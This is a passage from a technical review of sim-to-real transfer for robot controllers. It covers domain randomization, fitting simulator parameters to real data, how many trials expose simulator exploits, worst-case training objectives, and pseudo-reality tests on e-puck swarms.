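The first two policies differed only in their training ranges. The one with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation but far worse on the robot. The difference on the robot is too large to attribute to chance in the ten trials, though each policy was trained only once.

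The hand-chosen ranges were also out of date. OpenAI had tuned them for an earlier version of the robot and simulator, where a policy averaged 18.8 successes. The same policy averaged 4.0 on the newer setup. The comparison therefore shows that ADR can replace retuning after the hardware changes, but not that it beats ranges freshly tuned by hand.

Policies with wider ranges transferred better throughout the experiment, but they had usually trained for longer too. To separate the effect of range width from that of training time, Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch, in simulation, on fixed ranges that ADR had reached. Training took longer on wider ranges, and ADR reached a high score sooner than any of the new policies. Jakobi's first searches for the gantry robot used the full variation from the start and might have gone better with ranges that grew gradually.

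The Rubik's cube results are well known but modest. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out. The full test required 43 moves (26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube). The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in 6 of 10 trials and all of it in 2. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent.

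OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), gives these rates as 60 and 20 percent. They came from trials using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, which the announcement does not mention where it gives the rates. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, the same policy got halfway in 2 trials and never finished. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

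ADR made less difference to the vision network, which estimated the cube's position and angles from images. Its orientation error on real images was 7.8 degrees with hand-chosen ranges and 7.5 degrees with ADR. A network trained without any randomization had an error of 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images, about as bad as guessing at random.

The team's results suggest that a more accurate model still helped, although the announcement presents ADR as removing the need for an accurate one. After the team improved and calibrated its model of the finger joints, the number of face rotations on a simplified real cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3, averaged over ten trials with each version.

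Widening the range may also stop helping. *AffordSim* (2026) compared training sets with different amounts of variation in the object's position, testing whether a real robot could put a banana on a plate when the banana was placed within a 10 cm window. Its strongest model's success rate rose from 10 percent without such variation to 50 percent with a 20 cm range, then fell to 40 percent with a 30 cm range. The drop is one trial out of ten, and the wider ranges also came with more training examples, so the result suggests a plateau at most.

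### Current versions with preset endpoints

ADR is still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), for example, uses it to widen the ranges of sensor noise, delays and physical properties while a simulated hand learns to turn a cube. Other recent projects use the name for a simpler method, a curriculum in which the engineer chooses the final settings and the policy's success determines only how quickly training reaches them.

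Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms with many-fingered hands this way in *ADEPT*. Their curriculum has 50 levels and moves up a level whenever the success rate exceeds 40 percent. Gravity starts at zero and reaches its normal strength at the last level, so the policy can learn to handle objects before it has to support their full weight. This makes learning easier, but it does not test whether the policy depends on a particular value of gravity, because the real value is known and training ends there.

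The final policies used cameras and were trained with further randomization. They succeeded in 3 to 6 of 10 real trials, depending on the task, and in 8 of 10 on the hardest peg-insertion task when the hand also had touch sensors. These results show that the whole system can transfer, but they don't measure how much the curriculum contributed. *AnyViewDex* (2026) also uses 50 levels for one of its tasks, and *DexFormer* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10.

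In *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) begin widening the ranges once the policy passes a set success rate. The ranges then grow toward their preset limits with every episode, even if the policy's performance drops. A language model can also propose the ranges. According to He and Xu, the DrEureka system did this and matched human-designed pipelines.

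### Fitting the distribution to the real robot

ADR uses real-robot data only to set the starting values. Fitting methods use it to choose p(ξ), the distribution over the simulator parameters ξ.

In SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues published in 2019, the engineer trains a policy on an initial distribution and runs it both on the real robot and in simulation. The algorithm compares the movements and shifts the distribution so that the simulated ones resemble the real ones more closely, and the cycle repeats. He and Xu point out that this does not require a reward signal from the real robot. That is convenient for a task such as opening a drawer, where recording the joint angles is easier than building a system to score each attempt.

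BayRn, by Muratore and colleagues, compares scores instead. It trains a policy on one distribution, measures that policy's score on the real robot, and repeats this for other distributions. Each measurement requires a full training run, so BayRn uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next distribution to try from a statistical estimate of how the real score depends on the distribution. The chosen distribution doesn't have to describe the robot accurately. For example, BayRn will choose exaggerated friction if that produces the best policy. It therefore aims for transfer, which is a looser standard than SimOpt's goal of making the movements match.

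Both methods alternate between training and real trials, which can be slow and may damage the robot. Offline domain randomization avoids this by fitting the distribution to existing recordings before training starts. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) describes several versions. DROID matches the simulator to a single human demonstration, BayesSim trains a network to estimate which parameters are likely given the recordings, and DROPO fits the center and spread of a bell-shaped distribution. The paper reports that DROPO transferred better than the other two and better than uniform ranges on standard benchmarks.

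The version that Fickinger and colleagues analyze resembles DROPO. Each recorded transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method chooses the distribution that makes the recordings most probable:

maximize Σ log E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of P(s′ | s, a, ξ)

P is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ would produce the recorded next state, and the sum runs over all the transitions.

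Suppose a motor command in the simulator moves a joint by ξ radians, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. The real joint's movements average 1.00 radian with a standard deviation of 0.05. The simulator's noise accounts for 0.04², or 0.0016, of the total variance of 0.05², or 0.0025. Variation in ξ has to account for the remaining 0.0009, so the best-fitting distribution of ξ has a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of √0.0009, or 0.03.

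If the noise had accounted for all of the spread, the fitted width would have been zero. The width therefore measures the variation in the recordings that the simulator could not otherwise produce, and does not allow for errors that don't appear in the recordings.

The formula also assumes a separate draw of ξ for each transition, while training normally keeps one draw for a whole trial. If the leftover variation comes from the joint sticking at random moments, the fit reproduces the size of that variation but turns it into joints that are slightly strong or slightly weak throughout a trial.

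### What the theory assumes

Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that uniform domain randomization can limit the gap between the best possible score on the real robot and the score of the policy trained with randomization. Their result covers a finite set of N candidate simulators, each equally likely to come up in training. It assumes that the real robot behaves exactly like one of them and, in its simplest form, that any two of them differ clearly. It also assumes that training finds the best policy for the whole set, and that this policy can use everything it has observed so far in the trial.

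Fickinger and colleagues tighten the bound so that it grows as N³ log N for trials of fixed length, where N is the number of simulators. Doubling N therefore makes the bound more than eight times as large.

The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller. For N simulators and trials of H steps, the full expression is a constant times N³ log(NH), which quickly becomes uninformative as N grows. If a trial has 1,000 steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1,000 points. With a constant of 1, the bound is already about 1,065 for five simulators. An ordinary range contains infinitely many parameter values, so the bound is more useful as a reason to leave out unnecessary candidates than as a way to calculate a range.

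For offline domain randomization, Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters as the number of recorded transitions grows. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The simulator reproduces the real robot exactly at some parameter value, ξ*, and the recordings capture the full state.
- The recorded transitions are independent samples.
- The simulator's outcome probabilities have an upper limit and change continuously with the parameters, and the search covers a bounded region.
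- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution that the search considers.
- Only a distribution with all its weight on ξ* reproduces the real robot's behavior.

The chance that the fit is off by more than any given amount then shrinks to zero. If small changes in the distribution also have a limited effect on the log-probability of every transition, the fit converges with probability one. The paper discusses ways to relax some conditions, including independence, which successive moments of one robot's movement clearly violate.

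In the limit the fitted distribution has zero width. That makes sense under the first assumption, because an engineer who knows ξ* has a perfect simulator and nothing left to randomize. But a perfect simulator also has no exploits, since exploits come from errors in the model itself. The theorem covers only uncertainty about the parameters of a correct model, so it does not apply to exploits.

The last assumption often fails too. If a joint's acceleration is its motor torque divided by its inertia, recordings of free movement determine only the ratio. A strong motor with a heavy arm fits the recordings as well as a weak motor with a light one, but the two behave differently when the robot picks something up.

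### How an exploit can survive

ADR's final ranges show what the policy can tolerate. For gravity, the range ended at 6 to 14 m/s², although real gravity varies by only about half a percent across the Earth's surface. Such a range may prepare a policy for other errors that have similar effects, but it does not estimate any real-world quantity. ADR also cannot detect when a range stops short of the real value, for example when the policy handles delays of up to 10 milliseconds but the real delay is 30.

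Stopping the widening early can even protect an exploit. In the first section's example, suppose that controller A's exploit works only while friction is below 1.0, so that A scores 10 there and 1 elsewhere, while controller B scores 7 everywhere. ADR has widened the friction range to between 0.8 and 1.0 and then moves the upper edge to 1.02. The exploit fails in about 9 percent of ordinary draws, so A still averages about 9.2 and stays ahead of B. At the edge itself A scores only 1, which is below any sensible threshold, so ADR moves the edge back. With a fixed range from 0.8 to 1.4, the exploit would have failed in two thirds of the draws, and B would have had the higher average.

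After training with ADR, an engineer should therefore compare each final range with the values the real robot could plausibly have. If a range stopped growing before it covered those values, the task may be hard at that point, or the policy may rely on something that exists for only some of them. The same check works on a policy trained in another way. Akkaya and colleagues ran ADR on their hand-tuned policy, without training it further, to see how far the ranges would grow.

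ADR also varies only what the engineer has listed. For the Rubik's cube, the list included some of the physics engine's contact settings. To cover effects missing from the simulator, the team added disturbances generated by a small neural network with random weights. The program drew new weights for each trial, so the disturbances followed a consistent pattern within a trial and a different one in the next. In simulation, using random networks worked better than training a network to be as disruptive as possible.

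Fitted distributions tend to fail in the opposite way, by being too narrow. The robotic fish's recordings contained little fast tail movement, so fitting the fluid coefficients to them would have revealed almost nothing about the flutter that the policy later used. The model also lacked a wake, which no choice of coefficients could have added. More recordings of the same slow strokes would only have narrowed the distribution around a model that was wrong for the flutter.

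SimOpt has an advantage here because it records the current policy on the real robot in every round. If that policy relies on an exploit, its real and simulated movements should differ, and if no parameter values can remove the difference, the simulator is probably missing something. BayRn would give such a policy a low score on the real robot, but it can only choose among the distributions that the engineer allows. Offline fitting has neither safeguard, since the policy may later do things that the recorded data don't cover.

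Fitting is therefore most useful for Jakobi's base set, where physical quantities such as motor strength have true values. A contact-softness setting may have no true value, but a fitting method will select whichever number best reproduces the recordings and may allow very little variation around it. Tests for exploits need wide ranges for such settings, even when the data appear to justify narrow ones.

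## How many trials to run and how to combine their scores

Even a well-chosen range exposes an exploit only if some trials use simulators in which the exploit fails. An engineer has to decide how many simulators to sample and how to combine their scores. An exploit can go undetected by luck if there are too few trials, and it can go undetected after any number of trials if the scores are combined in an unsuitable way.

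### How many simulators to sample

Suppose that an exploit works in a share p of the simulators that the program can draw. If every trial uses a new, independent draw, the probability that the exploit works in all n trials is

pⁿ

Ten trials will usually reveal an exploit that fails in 30 percent of simulators, because its chance of passing all ten is only about 3 percent. An exploit that fails in 5 percent of simulators has about a 60 percent chance of passing ten trials, and it takes 59 trials to bring that chance below 5 percent. The number of trials needed to reach this 5 percent threshold is roughly 3 divided by the share of simulators in which the exploit fails, so an exploit that fails in 1 percent of them takes about 300 trials to catch.

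Only separate draws of the simulator count toward n. If ten trials start from different positions but all run in one sampled simulator, the first exploit still has a 70 percent chance of passing. With five trials in each of two sampled simulators, the chance is 49 percent.

A search also runs so many evaluations that some controllers will pass by luck. If evolution evaluates controllers with the first exploit 1,000 times, about 28 of those evaluations will contain no failure. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) points out that searches that keep their best scorers tend to fill up with solutions that had one lucky evaluation. Testing the high scorers again on new draws helps a lot, because the exploit has only about a 0.08 percent chance of getting through twenty trials without a failure.

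The second test has to use new draws, since a controller can adapt to a fixed set. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) evolved networks to balance two poles on a cart while the ground's slope and friction and the starting state varied between trials. When every generation faced the same set of conditions, the networks did best with 200 trials per evaluation. When the program drew a new set every generation, or every 100 generations, they did best with 25, and the resulting networks beat those from the fixed set however many trials the fixed set contained. A small set that keeps changing exposes a line of controllers to many conditions over time.

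Milano and colleagues then tested the evolved networks on 1,000 new random trials. A similar split makes sense when checking for exploits. A few dozen changing trials can be enough during the search, but a finished controller needs hundreds. These take little computation in total because there are few finished controllers to test.

Another option is to keep adding simulators until a statistical bound is small enough. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, train a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators and several reference policies on other sets. They measure how much each reference policy outscores the candidate on the reference policy's own training simulators. They use these differences to calculate an upper confidence bound on how much score the candidate loses by training on a limited sample.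 If the bound is above a chosen threshold, they start again with more simulators.

This bound covers only new draws from the same distribution. If an exploit works in every simulator the program can draw, the reference policies will probably find it too, and the candidate will appear to lose nothing.

### When the average favors the exploit

Like controller A in the first section, an exploit can fail in many trials and still have the best average. An exploit that scores 200 points in 70 percent of trials and 20 in the rest averages 146, which beats a controller that doesn't use the exploit and always scores 130. Running more trials makes the wrong choice more likely, because the exploit has the higher average about 65 percent of the time with ten trials and about 97 percent with 100.

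The engineer could instead compare low percentiles, the average of the worst tenth of trials, or the single worst score. The tenth percentile is the score that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. The table shows what four invented controllers would score over a very large number of trials.

| Controller | Average | Tenth percentile | Average of the worst tenth | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
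| Exploit that fails in 30 percent of trials | 146 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Exploit that fails in 5 percent of trials | 191 | 200 | 110 | 20 |
| Honest, always scores 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Honest, but falls and scores 0 in 2 percent of trials | 127 | 130 | 104 | 0 |

No column puts both honest controllers above both exploits. The tenth percentile catches the first exploit but misses the second, which fails too rarely to affect it. The average of the worst tenth catches both if the honest controller never falls. The worst score is the strictest measure, but a rare accident can give an honest controller a low score, and the chance of this depends on the number of trials. The controller that falls in 2 percent of trials has an 82 percent chance of completing ten trials without a fall, but only a 13 percent chance of completing 100.

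The average of the worst tenth of the scores seems the best compromise for selecting controllers automatically. When judging a finished controller, it is better to keep every score with the simulator parameters that produced it. The second exploit's scores would fall into two groups, at 200 and 20, and the engineer could check what the simulators in the lower group have in common.

### Training on the worst tenth

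Reinforcement learning can also directly optimize performance on the worst trials. The usual target is the conditional value at risk, which is the average score over the worst fraction ε of trials. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained a simulated one-legged hopper this way. For each policy update, it sampled 240 simulators with different masses, friction, damping and joint inertia, ran one trial in each, and used only the trials with the lowest scores.

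They tested the policies on a grid of physical parameters:

| Trials used for training | Average score | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in one nominal simulator | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All, in random simulators | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on the worst tenth lowered the average by 5 percent and more than doubled the tenth percentile. Training on the worst twentieth lowered the average further and barely improved the fifth percentile. The policy trained on the average had the same weakness as the invented exploit. Its median was high, but a quarter of its scores were below about 1,930. That alone does not show that the policy was exploiting the simulator, since some of the simulated hoppers may have been harder to control.

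With ε = 0.1, the method uses only 24 of its 240 trials for each update. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning became unstable if they used a small ε from the start, probably because the policy had too few good trials to learn from. So they trained on all the trials for the first 100 updates and on the worst ones for the next 100.

Pessimistic training has also had some success on a real four-legged robot. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) maximized the average score while requiring the score over the worst 25 or 5 percent of trials to stay above a set level. They compared the resulting policies with an ordinary one on the robot.

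| Training | Flat ground: success | Ramp: success | Turf with hidden obstacles: success | Flat ground: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 100% | 30% | 55% | 1.35 |
| Worst 25 percent constrained | 100% | 70% | 60% | 1.31 |
| Worst 5 percent constrained | 100% | 55% | 85% | 1.05 |

The most pessimistic policy failed to climb the ramp in 30 percent of attempts, and at full commanded speed it sometimes stopped moving forward. Concentrating on the worst cases naturally leads to this, because a robot that stands still rarely gets a terrible score. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per setting, but their percentages include 55 and 85, which are impossible with 15 trials but possible with 20. If there were 20, the difference between 30 and 70 percent on the ramp would have a p-value of about 0.03, which is moderate evidence given how many comparisons the table contains.

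There are still good arguments for averaging. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) defends it as less conservative than designing for the worst case. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) accepts it where engineers know or can check that good average performance carries over, but not where safety depends on conditions that are rare in training. He and Xu similarly conclude that pessimism helps when the target is unknown and failure is serious, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily. A test for exploits usually calls for pessimism, since the real robot might resemble one of the few simulators in which the controller fails.

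Training on the average may also give a poor result because the search fails to find a policy with a high average. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, across a range of masses and friction values. The resulting policy averaged 3,864 points on that range, while a policy trained without randomization averaged 5,659. The randomized policy had been trained to maximize this average, but the search apparently settled for doing well in the low-friction simulators, and the policy did badly elsewhere. With a higher friction range, the randomized policy was the most robust. Before blaming the scoring rule, an engineer should therefore test a policy trained without randomization on the same draws.

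### How much variation a search can use

Wider variation exposes more exploits, but it also makes each score depend more on luck. Carvalho and Nolfi measured this effect by scoring the same population twice, on independent draws, and comparing the two rankings. Their formula for the impact of variation is

IV = (1/s) Σ |r1ᵢ − r2ᵢ| / (s − 1)

Here s is the number of controllers, and r1ᵢ and r2ᵢ are the positions of controller i in the two rankings. IV is 0 if the rankings are identical. It is about 0.333 if they are unrelated, because two random positions are on average a third of the list apart. The signal-to-noise ratio is the share of that distance that remains:

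SNR = (0.333 − IV) / 0.333

If 40 controllers shift by 10 places on average, IV is 10/39, or 0.256, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 23 percent. (For a population this small, unrelated rankings actually give 0.342, which would raise the result to 25 percent. The correction is negligible for several hundred controllers.)

They applied the measure to five simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible: a hopper, a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Each generation had 40 controllers (500 for the humanoid), and they did ten runs for every setting. The program added noise to the robot's motor commands and varied its starting posture, with posture settings of 0.1 and 0.03 radians (about 6 and 2 degrees). The paper calls these figures variances, but they are probably standard deviations because they are in radians, not radians squared.

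With the larger posture variation and a fitness function designed for evolution, the signal ranged from 25 percent for the hopper down to 3 percent for the humanoid. The 500 humanoid controllers moved about 161 places in the ranking between evaluations, compared with 167 for random rankings. The other four robots learned to walk, but the humanoid never did. When posture varied by only 0.03 radians, it learned to walk in most runs.

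Evolution worked surprisingly well in the other tasks despite a weak signal. One likely reason is that the algorithm uses the whole population's scores to make each small change, so some of the errors cancel. The robots also handled noise in their motor commands better than different starting postures. They can correct a small disturbance at each step, but an awkward starting posture has its full effect at once.

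Noise even improved the final behavior in some runs. With a standard reward designed for reinforcement learning, most robots learned to stand still and collect a bonus of one point per step for not falling. Motor noise of 0.3 made this less likely in tests on the hopper, half-cheetah and ant. Controllers evolved with that much noise did better than those evolved with 0.01, even when the test used only 0.01. Standing still exploited a loophole in the reward rather than a flaw in the simulator, so variation can sometimes help against both kinds of exploit. Increasing the noise gradually, within a trial or over generations, did no better than keeping it constant.

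Carvalho and Nolfi also averaged each controller's score over 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 trials. They increased the total number of simulated steps in proportion, so the extra trials did not reduce the number of generations. More trials helped the hopper, ant and humanoid, made no significant difference to the half-cheetah, and made the walker worse. They suggest that many trials can favor mediocre but reliable strategies. A controller that walks very well half the time can rank first on a single trial and later become more reliable, but over ten trials a steadier, slower controller may eliminate it early.

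The study is a limited guide to exploits because it varied postures and motor noise but not the simulator's physics, and it used no real robots. But its measure is easy to reuse and helps engineers tell whether a search has failed because of too much variation, a problem Jakobi left open. If a run makes no progress and the signal is near zero, the engineer should add trials or reduce the variation. If the signal is strong, the variation is probably not the obstacle. A weak signal in a run that is still improving needs no correction.

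### Confidence bounds for tests on the real robot

The formula pⁿ also gives the strength of a series of successes on the real robot. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as |
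|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The third row is the T-maze result. The bounds in the table are one-sided, which is suitable when only the highest plausible failure rate matters. Many papers report two-sided intervals, which are a little wider. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a two-sided interval with a lower limit of 83.2 percent success. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists two-sided intervals for every possible result of ten trials, using a slightly different approximation. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 percent, and eight with a rate anywhere from 49 to 94 percent.

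All these figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or run back to back. We may learn little about performance on a cold morning with a worn battery from sixty runs on one afternoon with a full one. The starting position can matter too, as it did for the gantry robot. Spreading a limited number of trials over different days, batteries and starting positions is better than repeating one convenient setup.

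The bound also applies only to the controller tested, not to the method that produced it. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) found that worst-case scores differed greatly between policies trained with the same randomized procedure. On one simulated task, the normalized score averaged −0.43 over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.96.

Comparing two controllers takes more trials than showing that one of them works. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy (at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power). Estimating a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials, as both *RoboLab* (2026) and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculate, but few robot experiments run that many.

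An exploit often fails badly on the real robot, and large differences take fewer trials to detect. The same calculation gives only about 20 trials per policy for success rates of 50 and 90 percent. The engineer should fix the number of trials in advance or use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks of the results. An ordinary confidence bound is too optimistic if the engineer stops as soon as the robot has done well for a while.

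## Testing a finished controller in simulators it was not trained in

Testing a controller with new parameter values drawn from the training ranges cannot expose an exploit that works throughout those ranges. To catch such an exploit, an engineer can run the finished controller in a simulator that differs from the one used to design it. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, call such a simulator a pseudo-reality because it stands in for the real world.

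The pseudo-reality has to differ from the design simulator in something that the exploit depends on. If a robot walks by exploiting an error in the contact formula, it may score just as well in a test simulator with the same formula and noisier sensors. The engineer also has to keep the pseudo-reality out of the search. Once its scores help decide which controllers survive, it is effectively part of the design simulator, and the search can find exploits that work in both.

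### Two simulators that differ only in noise

Ligot and Birattari compared three programs that automatically design controllers for swarms of e-puck robots. EvoStick evolves the connection weights of a neural network. Vanilla and Chocolate assemble a controller from six ready-made behaviors, such as moving toward a light, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor. The two modular programs differ only in their search algorithms.

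The swarms had two missions. In foraging, a robot collects an imaginary item by driving onto a black patch and delivers it by driving to a white nest with a light behind it. In aggregation, all the robots should gather on the same one of two black patches.

Francesca and colleagues had earlier found that EvoStick beat Vanilla on these missions in simulation but lost to it on 20 real robots. Ligot and Birattari call this a rank inversion. For someone choosing a controller, a rank inversion is worse than a uniform drop in scores, because if every controller lost 30 percent of its score on the real robots, the best one in simulation would still be the best choice.

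They looked for a pseudo-reality that would reproduce Francesca's result and stopped at the first one that did. It differed from the design simulator in three noise settings. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, list the values, along with the ranges from which they later sampled further simulators:

| Setting | Design simulator | Pseudo-reality | Range for sampled simulators |
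|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed noise | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Proximity sensor noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensor noise | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Ground sensor noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbor | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

The number for the wheels is the standard deviation of a bell-shaped error distribution. The number for the first three kinds of sensor is the largest error the program can add or subtract at each step.

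The light sensors changed most. Their readings run from 0 to 1, so an error of up to 0.9 makes a single reading nearly useless. EvoStick's networks have no memory, so they cannot average several readings before acting. If the simulator clips readings to the 0 to 1 range, the noise also shifts the average reading, to 0.225 in complete darkness and 0.775 at full brightness.

EvoStick's controllers scored much worse in the pseudo-reality and fell behind Vanilla's, as they had on the real robots. *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (Ligot and Birattari, 2020) reports a p-value of 2.69 × 10⁻⁶⁷ for EvoStick's drop in foraging. A rank test can produce a value that small only with roughly 200 or more runs in each simulator. The drop is therefore not due to chance, but the p-value does not measure its size.

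The researchers had chosen the noise settings to produce this result, so it was almost certain to occur. They then drew many simulators evenly from the ranges in the table and again found performance drops, so the drops did not depend on one hand-picked simulator. But they had also tuned these ranges to imitate the real-robot results, and about 97 percent of the draws have more light noise than the design simulator.

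### Why the test simulator need not be more complex

Engineers often attribute the reality gap to the real world being more complex than any simulator. On that view, a good test simulator should be more detailed than the design simulator, which is why Koos and colleagues previously paired a simple simulator with a more accurate one.

Ligot and Birattari tested this view by swapping the roles of their two simulators. They designed controllers in the noisier simulator, ran them in the original, less noisy one, and found similar drops in performance and rank inversions. The two simulators use the same equations and the same five settings, so neither has a more complex structure.

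This is probably because the search selected controllers that happened to suit the noise in its simulator, so almost any change could make them less effective. The light seeker that needed doubled noise in Jakobi's 1995 experiment failed this way when it moved to a real robot with less noise. In a doctoral thesis, Ligot (2023) compares the reality gap to the generalization problem in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

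The swap shows that performance can drop without added complexity, but complexity may still matter. Real robots can get stuck on each other in ways that a simulator leaves out, and changing the noise will not add that effect.

### Predictions checked against real swarms

A pseudo-reality is more useful if it predicts real scores better than the design simulator does. In 2022, Ligot and Birattari tested whether it does, using 1,021 controllers that seven earlier studies had run on real e-pucks. Eighteen methods had produced the controllers for 45 missions, all with the same design simulator.

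For each controller, they calculated the error of the predicted score:

error = ((predicted − real) / real)²

An error of 1.0 means the prediction is off by 100% of the real score, and an error of 0.25 means it is off by 50%. The researchers also compared 43,520 pairs of controllers to see how often each simulator correctly predicted which one did better on the real robots.

| Simulator used for the prediction | Median error, all controllers | Median error, neural networks | Median error, modular controllers | Correct choices between two controllers |
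|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design simulator | 1.0 | almost 26 | 0.1 | 47% |
| Fixed pseudo-reality | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 54% |
| One randomly sampled simulator | 0.41 | 1.58 | 0.1 | 51% |

The fixed pseudo-reality cut the typical misprediction from 100 percent of the real score to about 51 percent. Almost all the improvement came from the neural networks. For them, the design simulator's predictions were typically off by about five times the real score, while for modular controllers all three predictions were similar.

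However, the error formula is biased toward noisier simulators. A prediction of zero always has an error of 1.0, so the design simulator's median error was no better than that of predicting zero for every controller. The same was true of the pseudo-reality for the neural networks. An overestimate can have an error far above 1.0, but an underestimate cannot exceed 1.0 unless it is negative. A noisier simulator usually gives lower scores, which can reduce the error even if it cannot distinguish a robust controller from a fragile one. Halving every score from the design simulator might also have reduced the error, but the study does not include that comparison.

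Choosing between two controllers is a fairer test, because halving all the scores would not change their order. The pseudo-reality had only a small advantage in this test. Choosing by its scores lost an average of 22 percent of the better controller's real score, compared with 26 percent for the design simulator. Each controller appears in many of the 43,520 comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be.

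The pseudo-reality did best on pairs from different families of methods, such as a neural network and a modular controller. Its predictions were correct for 67 percent of these pairs, compared with 51 percent for the design simulator. Always choosing the modular controller might have worked as well, without running a simulation. When both controllers came from the same family, all three predictions were right less than half the time. So this test may help identify a fragile type of controller, but there is little reason to use it to choose between two similar networks.

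Sampling more simulators and using the median score reduced the error from 0.41 to about 0.30 with 50 simulators, but there was no significant difference between using 10 and 500. The median is a sensible way to predict a typical score, but it hides exploits that fail in only a minority of the simulators.

### Designing controllers in the pseudo-reality

If the pseudo-reality predicts real scores better, it might make sense to design controllers in it from the start. Ligot and Birattari tried this with EvoStick and Chocolate on foraging and aggregation. They produced 80 controllers, half in each simulator, and ran each once on 20 real robots.

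| Method | Designed in | Average drop on the real robots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | original simulator | 29% | 20 to 38% |
| Chocolate | pseudo-reality | 25% | 13 to 37% |
| EvoStick | original simulator | 81% | 74 to 88% |
| EvoStick | pseudo-reality | 86% | 80 to 92% |

The drops are relative to each controller's score in the simulator that produced it. The choice of simulator made no clear difference, and neither set of controllers performed better on the real robots. The pseudo-reality was evidently not a much more accurate model of the real world, so it had predicted real scores better at least partly because the controllers had not adapted to it.

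Ligot and Birattari suggest that a search could use such predictions to stop early or to discard candidates that seem unlikely to transfer. This could save many robot trials, but it is risky, and the engineer would then need another simulator for the final test.

### Nine kinds of evolved network on real robots

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) measured how large the problem can be on real robots. It compared EvoStick with eight other, more advanced methods for evolving neural networks, and used Chocolate and a simple random walk as reference points. Each design method produced ten controllers for each of five missions, using 200,000 simulation runs per controller. The team then tested the controllers on 20 real e-pucks.

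In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine kinds of network did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than the random walk. The small differences between the networks in simulation also disappeared, so using the simulated scores to choose among them would not have helped.

The videos suggest two causes. Simulated robots slid past each other and along walls, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. The simulator also modeled all the robots as identical, whereas real robots differ slightly in their sensors and motors. The simulated robots moved together in orderly circles, but some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths.

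Ligot and Birattari vary only the noise settings, so every simulator in their sampling range has the same fault with sliding. The extra noise can still reveal that a controller is fragile, but not how it will behave when robots jam against a wall. That may be one reason the predictions for neural networks remained so poor.

Hasselmann and colleagues point out that all the methods already used sensor and motor noise and random starting positions. This is a good reason not to rely on those precautions alone, but it is much weaker evidence about Jakobi's method, which would also have varied the noise levels, the friction and the differences between robots from one trial to the next.

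They attribute Chocolate's success to its small set of possible controllers, which leaves less room to fit the simulator's peculiarities. The random walk supports the idea that optimization causes the drop, since no search had tuned it and its score hardly changed. But its score could also be stable because a random walk depends on very little in the simulator. Chocolate also benefits from well-made behaviors that people wrote by hand, and the experiment cannot separate this benefit from that of having few possible controllers.

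### Using a pseudo-reality in place of robots

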